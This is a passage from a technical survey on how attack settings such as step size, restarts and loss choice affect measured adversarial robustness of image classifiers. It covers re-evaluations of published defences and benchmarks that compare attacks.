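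At low iteration counts, such curves partly reflect the step size. With Dong and colleagues' usual step of 0.15ε, a sign attack starting from the original image cannot reach the edge of the allowed region before its seventh iteration. The curves for the Carlini–Wagner attack also end early, because they ran it for 10 to 40 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 10 or 20 on ImageNet, compared with the original 10,000 per value of c. The curves therefore compare how fast the attacks progress but don't show how low accuracy would eventually fall.

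The full results in the FAB paper vary only the number of restarts. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of two networks adversarially trained under ℓ∞. PGD again ran for 150 iterations per start, and FAB for 100.

| Network | Norm and ε | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.35 | 32.1 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 23.8 |
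| MNIST | ℓ2, 2 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 57.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, 20 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 1.3 |

On the MNIST network, the gain from restarts depended strongly on ε. Using 100 restarts gained 3.7 points at ε = 0.3 and 18.3 points at ε = 0.35, so an experiment at ε = 0.3 alone would understate how much restarts can help.

The last row shows that a plateau can be misleading. A hundred restarts lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.1 percentage points, so the attack appears to have converged at 32.8%, but FAB left only 1.3% of the images correctly classified. PGD had stopped improving because nearly all its runs failed on the same images, although adversarial examples existed for almost all of those images. A curve plotted against iterations can also level off misleadingly if the attack enters one of the cycles that Doldo and colleagues documented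 in 2025.

### Extra steps in a targeted sign attack

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, report that extra steps helped untargeted sign attacks on MNIST much more than targeted ones. The untargeted success rate, averaged over the ten digits, was 16% after one step, 84% after three and 97% after five. In the targeted test, they tried to turn 1,135 images of the digit 1 into a 0 and failed on all of them.

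Wei and colleagues print the step size of the untargeted test as 0.005, probably a misprint for 0.05. Five steps of 0.005 move a pixel by at most 0.025. In the FAB tests, an undefended MNIST network kept 91.9% robust accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts at ε = 0.03, so a 97% success rate at a smaller distance is hard to believe. A step of 0.05 also fits Wei and colleagues' other results, in which a single step of that size succeeded on fewer than 35% of the images of any digit.

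The targeted finding rests on one unusually hard pair of digits. Wei and colleagues also ran a different targeted attack, which changes up to 15% of the pixels. It turned a 1 into an 8 in 97% of cases and into a 0 in 0.1%. Across all the original digits, 0 was the hardest target, with an average success rate of 0.8%. A distant target needs more movement, and Wei and colleagues don't report the iteration count for the failed test, so the attack may have stopped too early. Testing whether targeted attacks gain less from extra steps would require success rates at several iteration counts for many pairs.

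Repeating small steps can succeed where one large step fails, although Wei and colleagues suggest that it may not help. In the three-class example, a single sign step on the logit margin from (2, 1) reaches class C only if ε is at least 3, whereas the six steps of 0.4 described earlier succeed with ε = 2.

### Attacks on a network without its gradients

Extra iterations can make an attack less effective when the attacker computes the perturbation on one or more source networks and uses it against a hidden network, whose gradients are unavailable. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured this for targeted sign attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They used three groups of two to five source networks and attacked two hidden networks, a ResNet-152 and a VGG-16. They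 counted an attack as successful if the target was among the hidden network's five most probable classes, a looser criterion than usual.

The best step size was about 15, three quarters of the limit, and both larger and smaller steps did worse. Extra iterations helped with large steps but made results worse with steps of 5.

Wu and colleagues suggest that many small steps overfit the attack to the source network. The attack lowers the source's loss, but its success depends on the hidden network's loss. The two losses may fall together at first, because both networks have learned to recognise the same objects. Later, small steps may exploit quirks of the source that large steps are too coarse to follow, and lose some of the change that would have worked on both networks.

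Their untargeted tests with a limit of 15 support this account. They compared one step of 15 with five steps of 5. When a VGG-13 was the source, taking five steps raised the success rate against the similar VGG-16 from 58.8% to 90.7%, but lowered it from 35.5% to 26.8% against a ResNet-18, which shares less of the source's detail.

Wu and colleagues also smoothed the source network's gradient by averaging it over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. The averaged gradient was closer in direction to the hidden network's gradient. In one example, a small change along the averaged gradient altered the output of both a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. A change along the part of the gradient that averaging removed altered only the output of the ResNet, which had supplied the gradient.

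Attacks with averaged gradients were much more successful, but the tests do not show how much averaging helps when the number of gradient computations is fixed. In the targeted test, both versions took 20 steps of size 15. Averaging raised the top-five success rate against the ResNet-152 from 28.1% to 56.8% for one group of source models, but it used 20 times as many gradient computations. In an untargeted test, both versions used 100 gradient computations. For attacks computed on a DenseNet-121 and tested on the ResNet-152, the success rate was 50.1% without averaging and 80.6% with it. But the ordinary attack took 100 steps of size 1 and the averaged one took five steps of size 5, so part of this gain may come from the larger steps.

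A step size tuned for transfer to other networks is therefore a poor choice for a white-box robustness test, where the researcher wants the attack to overfit to the network being tested.

### How settings interact

An experiment that varies one attack setting can completely miss its effect if another setting is badly chosen. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports a clear example with a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and co-authors had trained with a new loss. At ε = 8/255, the network's robust accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy was 90.2% with step sizes of both ε/10 and ε/2. These results alone would suggest that step size does not matter and that the network is very robust.

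With all the logits divided by a million to prevent saturation, the same attack gave 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2. This gap of more than ten points appeared only after the rescaling made the gradients usable. FAB gave 0.3% without rescaling.

The number of restarts can also change which attack looks stronger. On the adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.2, FAB with one start reduced accuracy to 94.6%, compared with 95.0% for PGD. With 100 starts, PGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for FAB. These gaps are only a few images in a thousand, but the order also reversed at ε = 0.3, where PGD led by 0.9 points with 100 starts.

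Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one start, then using the remaining computation for restarts. This saves a lot of time, but it assumes that the settings that work best with one start also work best with many. An attack gains little from restarts if its runs all end in much the same place, so one whose runs vary widely can be weaker with one start but stronger with many. Researchers can check for this by comparing the best two or three configurations again with the full number of restarts.

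## Published defences tested again with stronger settings

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and they may not look hard for a stronger attack once their first one fails. Others have since repeated many of these tests with stronger attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines because most papers that proposed defences had soon turned out to be wrong. Unlike a controlled experiment, a repeated test often changes the loss, the step size and the number of steps together, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered. But it does give a minimum for how much the published figure overstated the defence's robustness.

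### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training two networks of the same size, one after the other. During training, both networks divide their logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The first network learns from ordinary labels. The second learns from the first one's probabilities, which might give a badly written 7 a 40% chance of being a 1. The second network then uses T = 1 to classify new inputs.

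Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with a targeted attack that sets up to 112 pixels to an extreme value. Across 100 images with nine targets each, distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Higher temperatures generally worked better. On MNIST, the success rate was 91% at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20. The gradients also shrank, by factors of up to 10³⁰, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

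Carlini and Wagner gave a different explanation for the small gradients the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Distillation divides the logits by T during training, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. In their copy of the defence, the average ℓ1 norm of the logits was 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. If two logits differ by 5 after division by 100, they differ by 500 when T is set back to 1, which is far more than enough to round the smaller one's probability to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is then also zero, so an attack that follows it doesn't change the input, however many steps it takes.

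Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before computing the gradient and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled network, the attack then produced the target class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed slightly more pixels. The comparison isn't quite fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

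In their longer paper of August 2016, Carlini and Wagner used the logit margin to attack distilled networks and succeeded every time in ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When they varied the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the older attack failed more often as T rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. The average ℓ2 distance found by the new attack had almost no correlation with T (−0.05).

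Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. Their measurements support this better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. For an average target, distillation raised the ℓ2 distance of their attack from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST (25%) and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 (about 80%). The CIFAR-10 increase may be a real gain in robustness or only a difference between two training runs. They also could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by the distillation temperature T.

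### Adversarial logit pairing

Distillation stopped attacks by removing the gradient. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) left a usable gradient, and the attacks in the original paper mostly stopped too soon. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made during training. They added a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of each clean image and those of its adversarial version:

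training loss + λ · average of ‖Z(x) − Z(x + δ)‖₂²

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. In the same tests, adversarial training without pairing had 3.9% accuracy, and the best earlier defence had 1.5%. Each figure is the lowest accuracy over eight kinds of attack, aimed at a random class or the least likely one. The paper used targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by changing the predicted class from one breed of dog to a similar breed.

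No attack took more than ten steps or a step longer than 2/255, so none could move more than 20/255 from its random starting point. Covering the whole allowed region from a random start requires 32/255. The same attacks still reduced the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training to 3.9%. Ten steps were therefore nearly enough for one network and far too few for the other, which made the gap between the two defences look large.

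In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from the default 20 to 100. This alone lowered accuracy significantly, although they don't report by how much. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. With random targets and the same limit of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model assigned 98.6% of images to the target class and the remaining 0.8% to other wrong classes. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

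Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. The ALP network's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with a dip close to the original image. Attacks on the ALP network took more steps to converge, but at 16/255 both networks' accuracy fell to roughly zero.

Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore come from different networks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of extra steps alone.

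In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the attack's step size and number of steps, then added restarts. They tested several models, including one that Kannan and colleagues had released, on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also tested logit squeezing, a relative of ALP that penalises large logits and takes less compute because it needs no adversarial examples in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent under attacks with random targets. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ε is 16.

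| Model | No attack | α = 2, K = 10, 1 start | α = 4, K = 400, 1 start | α = 4, K = 400, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| ALP, released model | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial training | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

The released ALP model looks more robust than adversarial training under the short attack (31.8% against 25.5%) but is far less robust under the strongest attack (3.6% against 16.3%). Adding ALP to adversarial training raises robustness by 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 images tested, and lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points.

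Restarts mattered most on MNIST. A network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy under 40 steps of 2.55, the usual setting for MNIST, and 39.0% under 200 steps of 50. Restarting the longer attack 10,000 times lowered accuracy to 5.0%. On a network trained with clean logit pairing, the attack succeeded from very few starting points for some images. If one start in 1,000 works, 100 restarts find an adversarial example about 10% of the time, while 10,000 almost always do.

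ALP itself did better on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, a network trained with ALP but without ordinary adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 88.0% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it kept 10.7%, and the best adversarially trained network without ALP kept 7.3%. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether these small gains were real or whether ALP was still preventing the attack from finding some adversarial examples.

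### Gradient masking

Distillation and logit pairing both involve gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, which it calls obfuscated gradients. It describes three kinds and an attack technique to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some part of the defence has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. Changing the pixel to 0.67 leaves the code the same, so the derivative is zero. The attack can run the real defence on the forward pass and replace the encoding with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. For a filter that barely changes the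 image, the replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

Stochastic gradients occur when a defence randomly changes the image or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attack averages the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long calculation on the image before classifying it, such as a search for a similar but more typical image. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the derivative of that calculation, or search only among images that the calculation would leave unchanged.

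Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to all nine defences accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table shows the cases where the original claim and the new result can be compared directly.

| Defence | Data | Claimed accuracy | New accuracy | Change to the gradient |
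|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Image filters and random patching | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more typical one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the same ε, so adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust. The encoded network had been trained against a weak attack and couldn't withstand a stronger one. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, was one of two defences whose claims held up. The other was a variant of it, and its claimed accuracy was only 16% at half the usual ε.

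Defense-GAN, the partly defeated defence, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence changes them because its search for the nearest image is imperfect, and the attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

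### When more steps are enough

More steps would have exposed some of these defences, but not most. On the released ALP model and on networks with logit squeezing, plain PGD succeeded once it had more steps, longer steps or more starts. On a distilled network, the gradient of cross-entropy is zero, so extra steps achieve nothing. Extra steps also fail against thermometer encoding until the attack replaces the derivative with an approximation, as BPDA does. The number of steps then matters again, because BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

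Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers tested it with a single step along a gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each step and corrected a division by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). By then, almost every new defence came with a test against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all 13, in most cases to that of the same network without the defence. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were always simpler than those in the original papers.

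They sorted the reasons the attacks succeeded into six themes. One theme is a better choice of optimiser and settings, including enough iterations and restarts. This theme applied to five of the 13 defences and was the only one for a method that trains several networks to disagree. In the other cases, the attack also needed another change, such as including a part of the defence that the original attack had ignored, concentrating on the defence's weakest part or using a different loss. Targeted losses were sometimes easier to formulate than untargeted ones. For several defences that try to detect adversarial images, the attack matched the internal features of a real image from another class instead of aiming at a class label.

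The loss was sometimes the wrong one to optimise, as well as being hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, the attack can fail even if the optimiser finds the best possible value, so changing the step size or iteration count cannot fix the problem.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 published models. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%. This shows that a fixed set of attacks can find many overestimates without anyone studying the defence. It does not show which setting caused each overestimate, because AutoAttack changes the loss, the step-size rule and the type of attack together. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic attack can replace one designed for the defence. The fact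 that AutoAttack has a special version for randomised defences supports their argument.

### New tests since 2024

The same problems recur in newer defences. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the noise and the averaging caused severe gradient masking. With standard adaptive techniques, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, both at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An earlier version of their report contained wrong results because a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Anyone repeating a test should therefore measure the size of every perturbation the attack returns.

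A bug in the original evaluation can change measured robustness more than any attack setting. The defence SABRE was published at a leading security conference in 2024, with a reported success rate of only 11% for the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces this figure to a mistake in the evaluation code. Correcting one line raised the success rate to 100%. The original results already showed signs of a problem, because accuracy was higher under attack than without one. An attack can always leave the image unchanged, so a competent attack can't make the classifier more accurate.

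*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) includes an adaptive test by the defence's own designers. The defence protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses a probe to detect adversarial images. If p is the probe's response and τ the threshold for detection, the attack maximises

cross-entropy − β · max(p − τ, 0)

where β sets how hard the attack tries to avoid detection. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 39.6% with β = 0, 27.2% with β = 0.1 and 34.7% with β = 1. A test with only the smallest or the largest value would have made the defence look 7 to 12 points better. Like the weight c in the Carlini–Wagner attack, β can be too small or too large, and a value between these three might give a lower figure still.

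### Checks on an attack

Several checks can reveal a weak attack even when the true robust accuracy is unknown. Most come from Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs.

1. Raise ε until the attack succeeds on every image. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attack can turn every image a uniform grey. An ordinary classifier gives all of these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. With a limit of 1, the attack can produce any image at all, so a targeted attack should succeed every time, provided the classifier ever outputs the target.
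2. Raise the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. The released ALP model failed this check between 20 and 100 steps.
3. Compare restarts. If a few starting points give a much higher loss than the rest, the attack probably needs more of them. Mosbach and colleagues also recommend a grid search over step sizes and step counts.
4. Compare the attack with weaker ones. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attack with full access should do at least as well as one without. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while its designers' own white-box attack had left 80%.
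5. Try random perturbations. If 100,000 random points within ε include an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are not helping.

Carlini and Wagner also suggest making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and testing them on the defended one. At a confidence of κ = 40, all of these examples transferred to a distilled MNIST network. Athalye and colleagues also advise combining several attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each defeat a different half of the images, each alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but the correct figure is 0%.

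An attack can pass the checks on steps and restarts and still perform poorly, as PGD did under ℓ1 in the comparison with FAB. Athalye and colleagues also warn that their signs of gradient masking may not catch every case.

### How researchers choose which defences to test

Researchers tend to retest defences that look weak. SABRE attracted attention because its reported results could not be true. Failed attempts to break a defence are also probably less likely to be published. The share of successes among these tests therefore overstates how often published defences fail. It also doesn't measure how much a typical robustness figure depends on the attack's settings. The individual results remain valid, since anyone can verify a successful perturbation regardless of how the defence was chosen.

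The surveys limit selection bias to different degrees. Athalye and colleagues tested every defence that met their conditions, so their seven out of nine is a fair count for one conference in one year. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers from three conferences before they knew the results and reported every case. But they took only one defence for each idea and looked for clear illustrations, so their 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how many defences fail. They also do not claim that the ideas are worthless, because some version of them might still improve robustness.

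## Comparisons of many attacks and configurations across many models

Running a large pool of attacks on a list of models fixed in advance avoids the bias of retesting only defences that look weak. It also lets researchers check whether the attack that works best on one model works best on others, which they have to assume when they test a new defence with a single default attack.

### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

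Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, describe an attack as a set of six choices.

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, DLR, or just the correct class's logit |
| Saliency map, which reweights the gradient before each step | two kinds, or none |
| Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Random start | yes or no |
| Carlini and Wagner's change of variables | yes or no |
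| Optimiser | plain gradient steps, Adam, or the update rule of APGD or FAB |

These options give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 combinations. Eight were known attacks and the other 568 were new. Sheatsley and colleagues ran them for 1,000 iterations, in ten trials, on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes) and four datasets for detecting phishing, malware or network intrusions. All the attacks were untargeted.

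They plotted the network's accuracy against each attack's budget, defined as the size of the perturbation plus θ times the computing time. Setting θ = 0 gives the usual comparison by size alone. The lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget forms a curve they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. They ranked each attack by the area between its curve and this one, with smaller areas ranking higher.

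Many of the new combinations beat the known attacks on an ordinary MNIST network. Under ℓ2, the best one brought accuracy below 1% with half the perturbation that Carlini–Wagner needed. Carlini–Wagner was the best known ℓ2 attack but ranked only 69th of 192. Under ℓ∞, the best combination needed 8% less perturbation than APGD with DLR, which ranked 17th. FAB and the older DeepFool, which both step towards a linear estimate of the boundary, never brought accuracy below 1%, so they ranked 137th and 136th. Yet their accuracy curves fell almost vertically at very small budgets. Sheatsley and colleagues could not explain this, and they prefer the area because it accounts for the whole curve.

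The study compared attack rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Under ℓ∞, rankings agreed almost perfectly between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between the two network-intrusion datasets. The CIFAR-10 ranking did not match the ranking on any other dataset under any norm. Adversarial training could also change the ranking on the same dataset. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An attack chosen because it works well on an undefended network may therefore work poorly on a defended one.

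Some options did well or badly almost everywhere. Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 hypotheses that one option is better than another under a given condition. On ordinary networks, all 86 significant results about the change of variables showed that attacks did better without it. Adam did better in half of its 503 significant comparisons with other optimisers, and a random start helped in 51 of 83. Other results depended on the network. Cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of pairs on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but in only about half on ordinary ones.

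These ranks apply to Sheatsley and colleagues' own versions of the attacks. Their FAB, for example, leaves out the pull towards the original image. They expected targeted attacks to rank in much the same order but did not test this. This is doubtful at least for the losses, because saturation weakens cross-entropy much more in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones.

### Searching for settings on each model

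If the best settings differ between models, researchers can tune them for each model separately. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) did this for FMN, the minimum-norm attack that adjusts its perturbation limit as it runs, and called the result HO-FMN in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images to tune combinations of two losses, two optimisers and four step-size schedules on nine robust models under ℓ∞.

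The loss made by far the largest difference. Across optimisers and schedules, average robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 64% and 68% with the logit margin and between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy. The AutoAttack average printed alongside is 64%, but it comes from RobustBench and was probably measured on different images. The HO-FMN figures for single models are all multiples of 2%, as a sample of 50 images would give, and some cross-entropy figures are 100%, which no model reaches on the full test set. On 1,000 separate images, Floris and colleagues found that two tuned versions using the logit margin performed comparably to AutoAttack.

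Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, extended the search to 12 models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They combined three losses (cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR) with four ways of updating the perturbation. These were Adam, its variant AdaMax, gradient descent with a cosine decay, and gradient descent that shortens the step when an image's loss stops improving. For each of the 12 configurations, the search works like this:

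1. Run the attack with eight widely spread sets of parameters, such as initial step size and momentum, and record the median distance for each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the median distance for untried parameters and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Try the parameters with the largest expected improvement over the best median so far. These may lie near a good earlier result or in a region the search has hardly explored.
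4. Add the new result and repeat from line 2 until the attack has run 32 times, then keep the parameters with the smallest median.

Mura and colleagues then ran the best configurations on 1,000 new images per dataset. The top-ranked configuration gave robust accuracies 1.9 to 3.9 points lower than default FMN, with an average difference of 2.6 points. It averaged only 0.3 points lower than the better of two APGD versions, one using cross-entropy loss and the other DLR loss. It was stronger than APGD on seven of the twelve models, equal on one and weaker on four. Mura and colleagues report beating APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but they count the best of three configurations on each model. The top-ranked configuration alone beat APGD on four of the nine.

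Some of the gain over default FMN may come from changes to the attack itself rather than from the search. Default FMN scales the gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1, so a first step on a CIFAR-10 image changes each of its 3,072 values by about 0.018 (root mean square). The new version takes sign steps, with initial sizes between 0.03 and 0.30 in the top-ranked CIFAR-10 configurations. In six of the nine cases, the best configuration was gradient descent with cosine decay and DLR, which is FMN's usual optimizer and schedule with a different loss. Some of the chosen step sizes are at an end of the search range, so better values may lie outside it.

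DLR's success here doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Sheatsley and colleagues, who found cross-entropy better on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared the two losses across all the other options, including poor ones, and a loss can do badly in most combinations and still be part of the best one. Mura and colleagues compared tuned attacks.

Tuning one configuration on 128 images took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for one run of the attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes nearly an hour, and the researcher has to repeat it for every new model. Once tuned, HO-FMN produced a full robustness curve for 128 images in about five seconds, while APGD needed at least 18 seconds for five rounds of binary search. The median distances were 0.053 and 0.054, a difference smaller than the search could resolve, since five halvings of a range of 32/255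 leave an interval of about 0.004.

### An equal budget and a common frontier

Papers that propose an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different models, settings and amounts of computation. Cina, Rony and colleagues built *AttackBench* (2024) to compare attacks under the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. They tested more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and found that very few attacks outperformed all the others. The implementations included versions of the same attack from different software libraries, and many had programming problems that weakened the attack or stopped it from running.

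AttackBench compares each attack with an attack frontier, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. This frontier is stricter than the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses the best single attack at each budget for all images.

The attack optimality index compares areas under robustness curves from 0 to ε_min, the smallest ε at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero:

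index = (ρ(0)·ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − area under the frontier)

Here ρ(0) is accuracy without an attack. The index is 1 if the attack's curve matches the frontier. In a made-up example, a model classifies three images correctly and the pool contains two attacks, P and R.

| Image | Distance found by P | Distance found by R | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
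| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε_min = 1.0. The area under each curve is the average distance, with distances above 1.0 counted as 1.0. The areas are 0.600 for P, 0.633 for R and 0.567 for the frontier. The index is 0.400/0.433 = 0.92 for P and 0.367/0.433 = 0.85 for R. R would have the same index if it had failed on the third image altogether.

Suppose we add a third attack to the pool, and it finds a distance of 0.7 for the third image but fails on the other two. The frontier then reaches zero at 0.7, and P's index drops to 0.86 although P has not changed. An index near 1 therefore means only that an attack comes close to the best of the attacks in the pool, all of which may still be far from the true smallest distance.

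### Dividing a query budget among attacks

AttackBench gives every attack the same budget and scores each one separately, while Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to split one budget among several attacks. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and their own APGD-min, and ran each for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, on 1,000 images per model. Every attack had a first untargeted run and nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Most attacks also had five random restarts. Any misclassification counted as a success.

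They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 17 of these to choose the ensemble for each norm and held out the other 13. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes whichever purchase looks best at the time:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each possible increase in a run's queries, calculate how much the ensemble's average index on the 17 models would rise, and divide by the number of added queries.
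3. Make the increase with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until the budget is used up or no increase helps.

If 100 more queries for one attack would add 0.2 points and 500 more for another would add 0.8, the procedure chooses the first because it adds more per query (0.0020 points versus 0.0016). This doesn't guarantee the best possible ensemble, but checking every division of the budget would take far too long. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a researcher can start with 4,000 queries and continue later.

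### When targeted runs are worth their cost

The allocations show when targeted runs help measure untargeted robustness. The table adds up the queries that each kind of run received.

| Norm | Targeted, budget 4,000 | Targeted, budget 8,000 | Targeted, budget 12,000 | Restarts, budget 12,000 | First runs, budget 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0 | 2,800 | 5,200 | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| ℓ1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,300 | 2,700 |
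| ℓ2 | 0 | 2,200 | 4,700 | 4,000 | 3,300 |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8,700 | 3,200 |

With 4,000 queries, the procedure allocated none to targeted runs under any norm. With 12,000, it allocated about 40% to them under ℓ0 and ℓ2, but almost none under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. When queries were limited, using different attacks and restarts thus worked better on average than targeted runs.

AutoAttack, by contrast, relies mostly on targeted runs. This is consistent with the allocations, because Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted runs of one attack, whereas a targeted run in the greedy procedure has to improve on several attacks already in the ensemble. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query ensemble already had an average index of 99.29% on the held-out models, which left little to gain.

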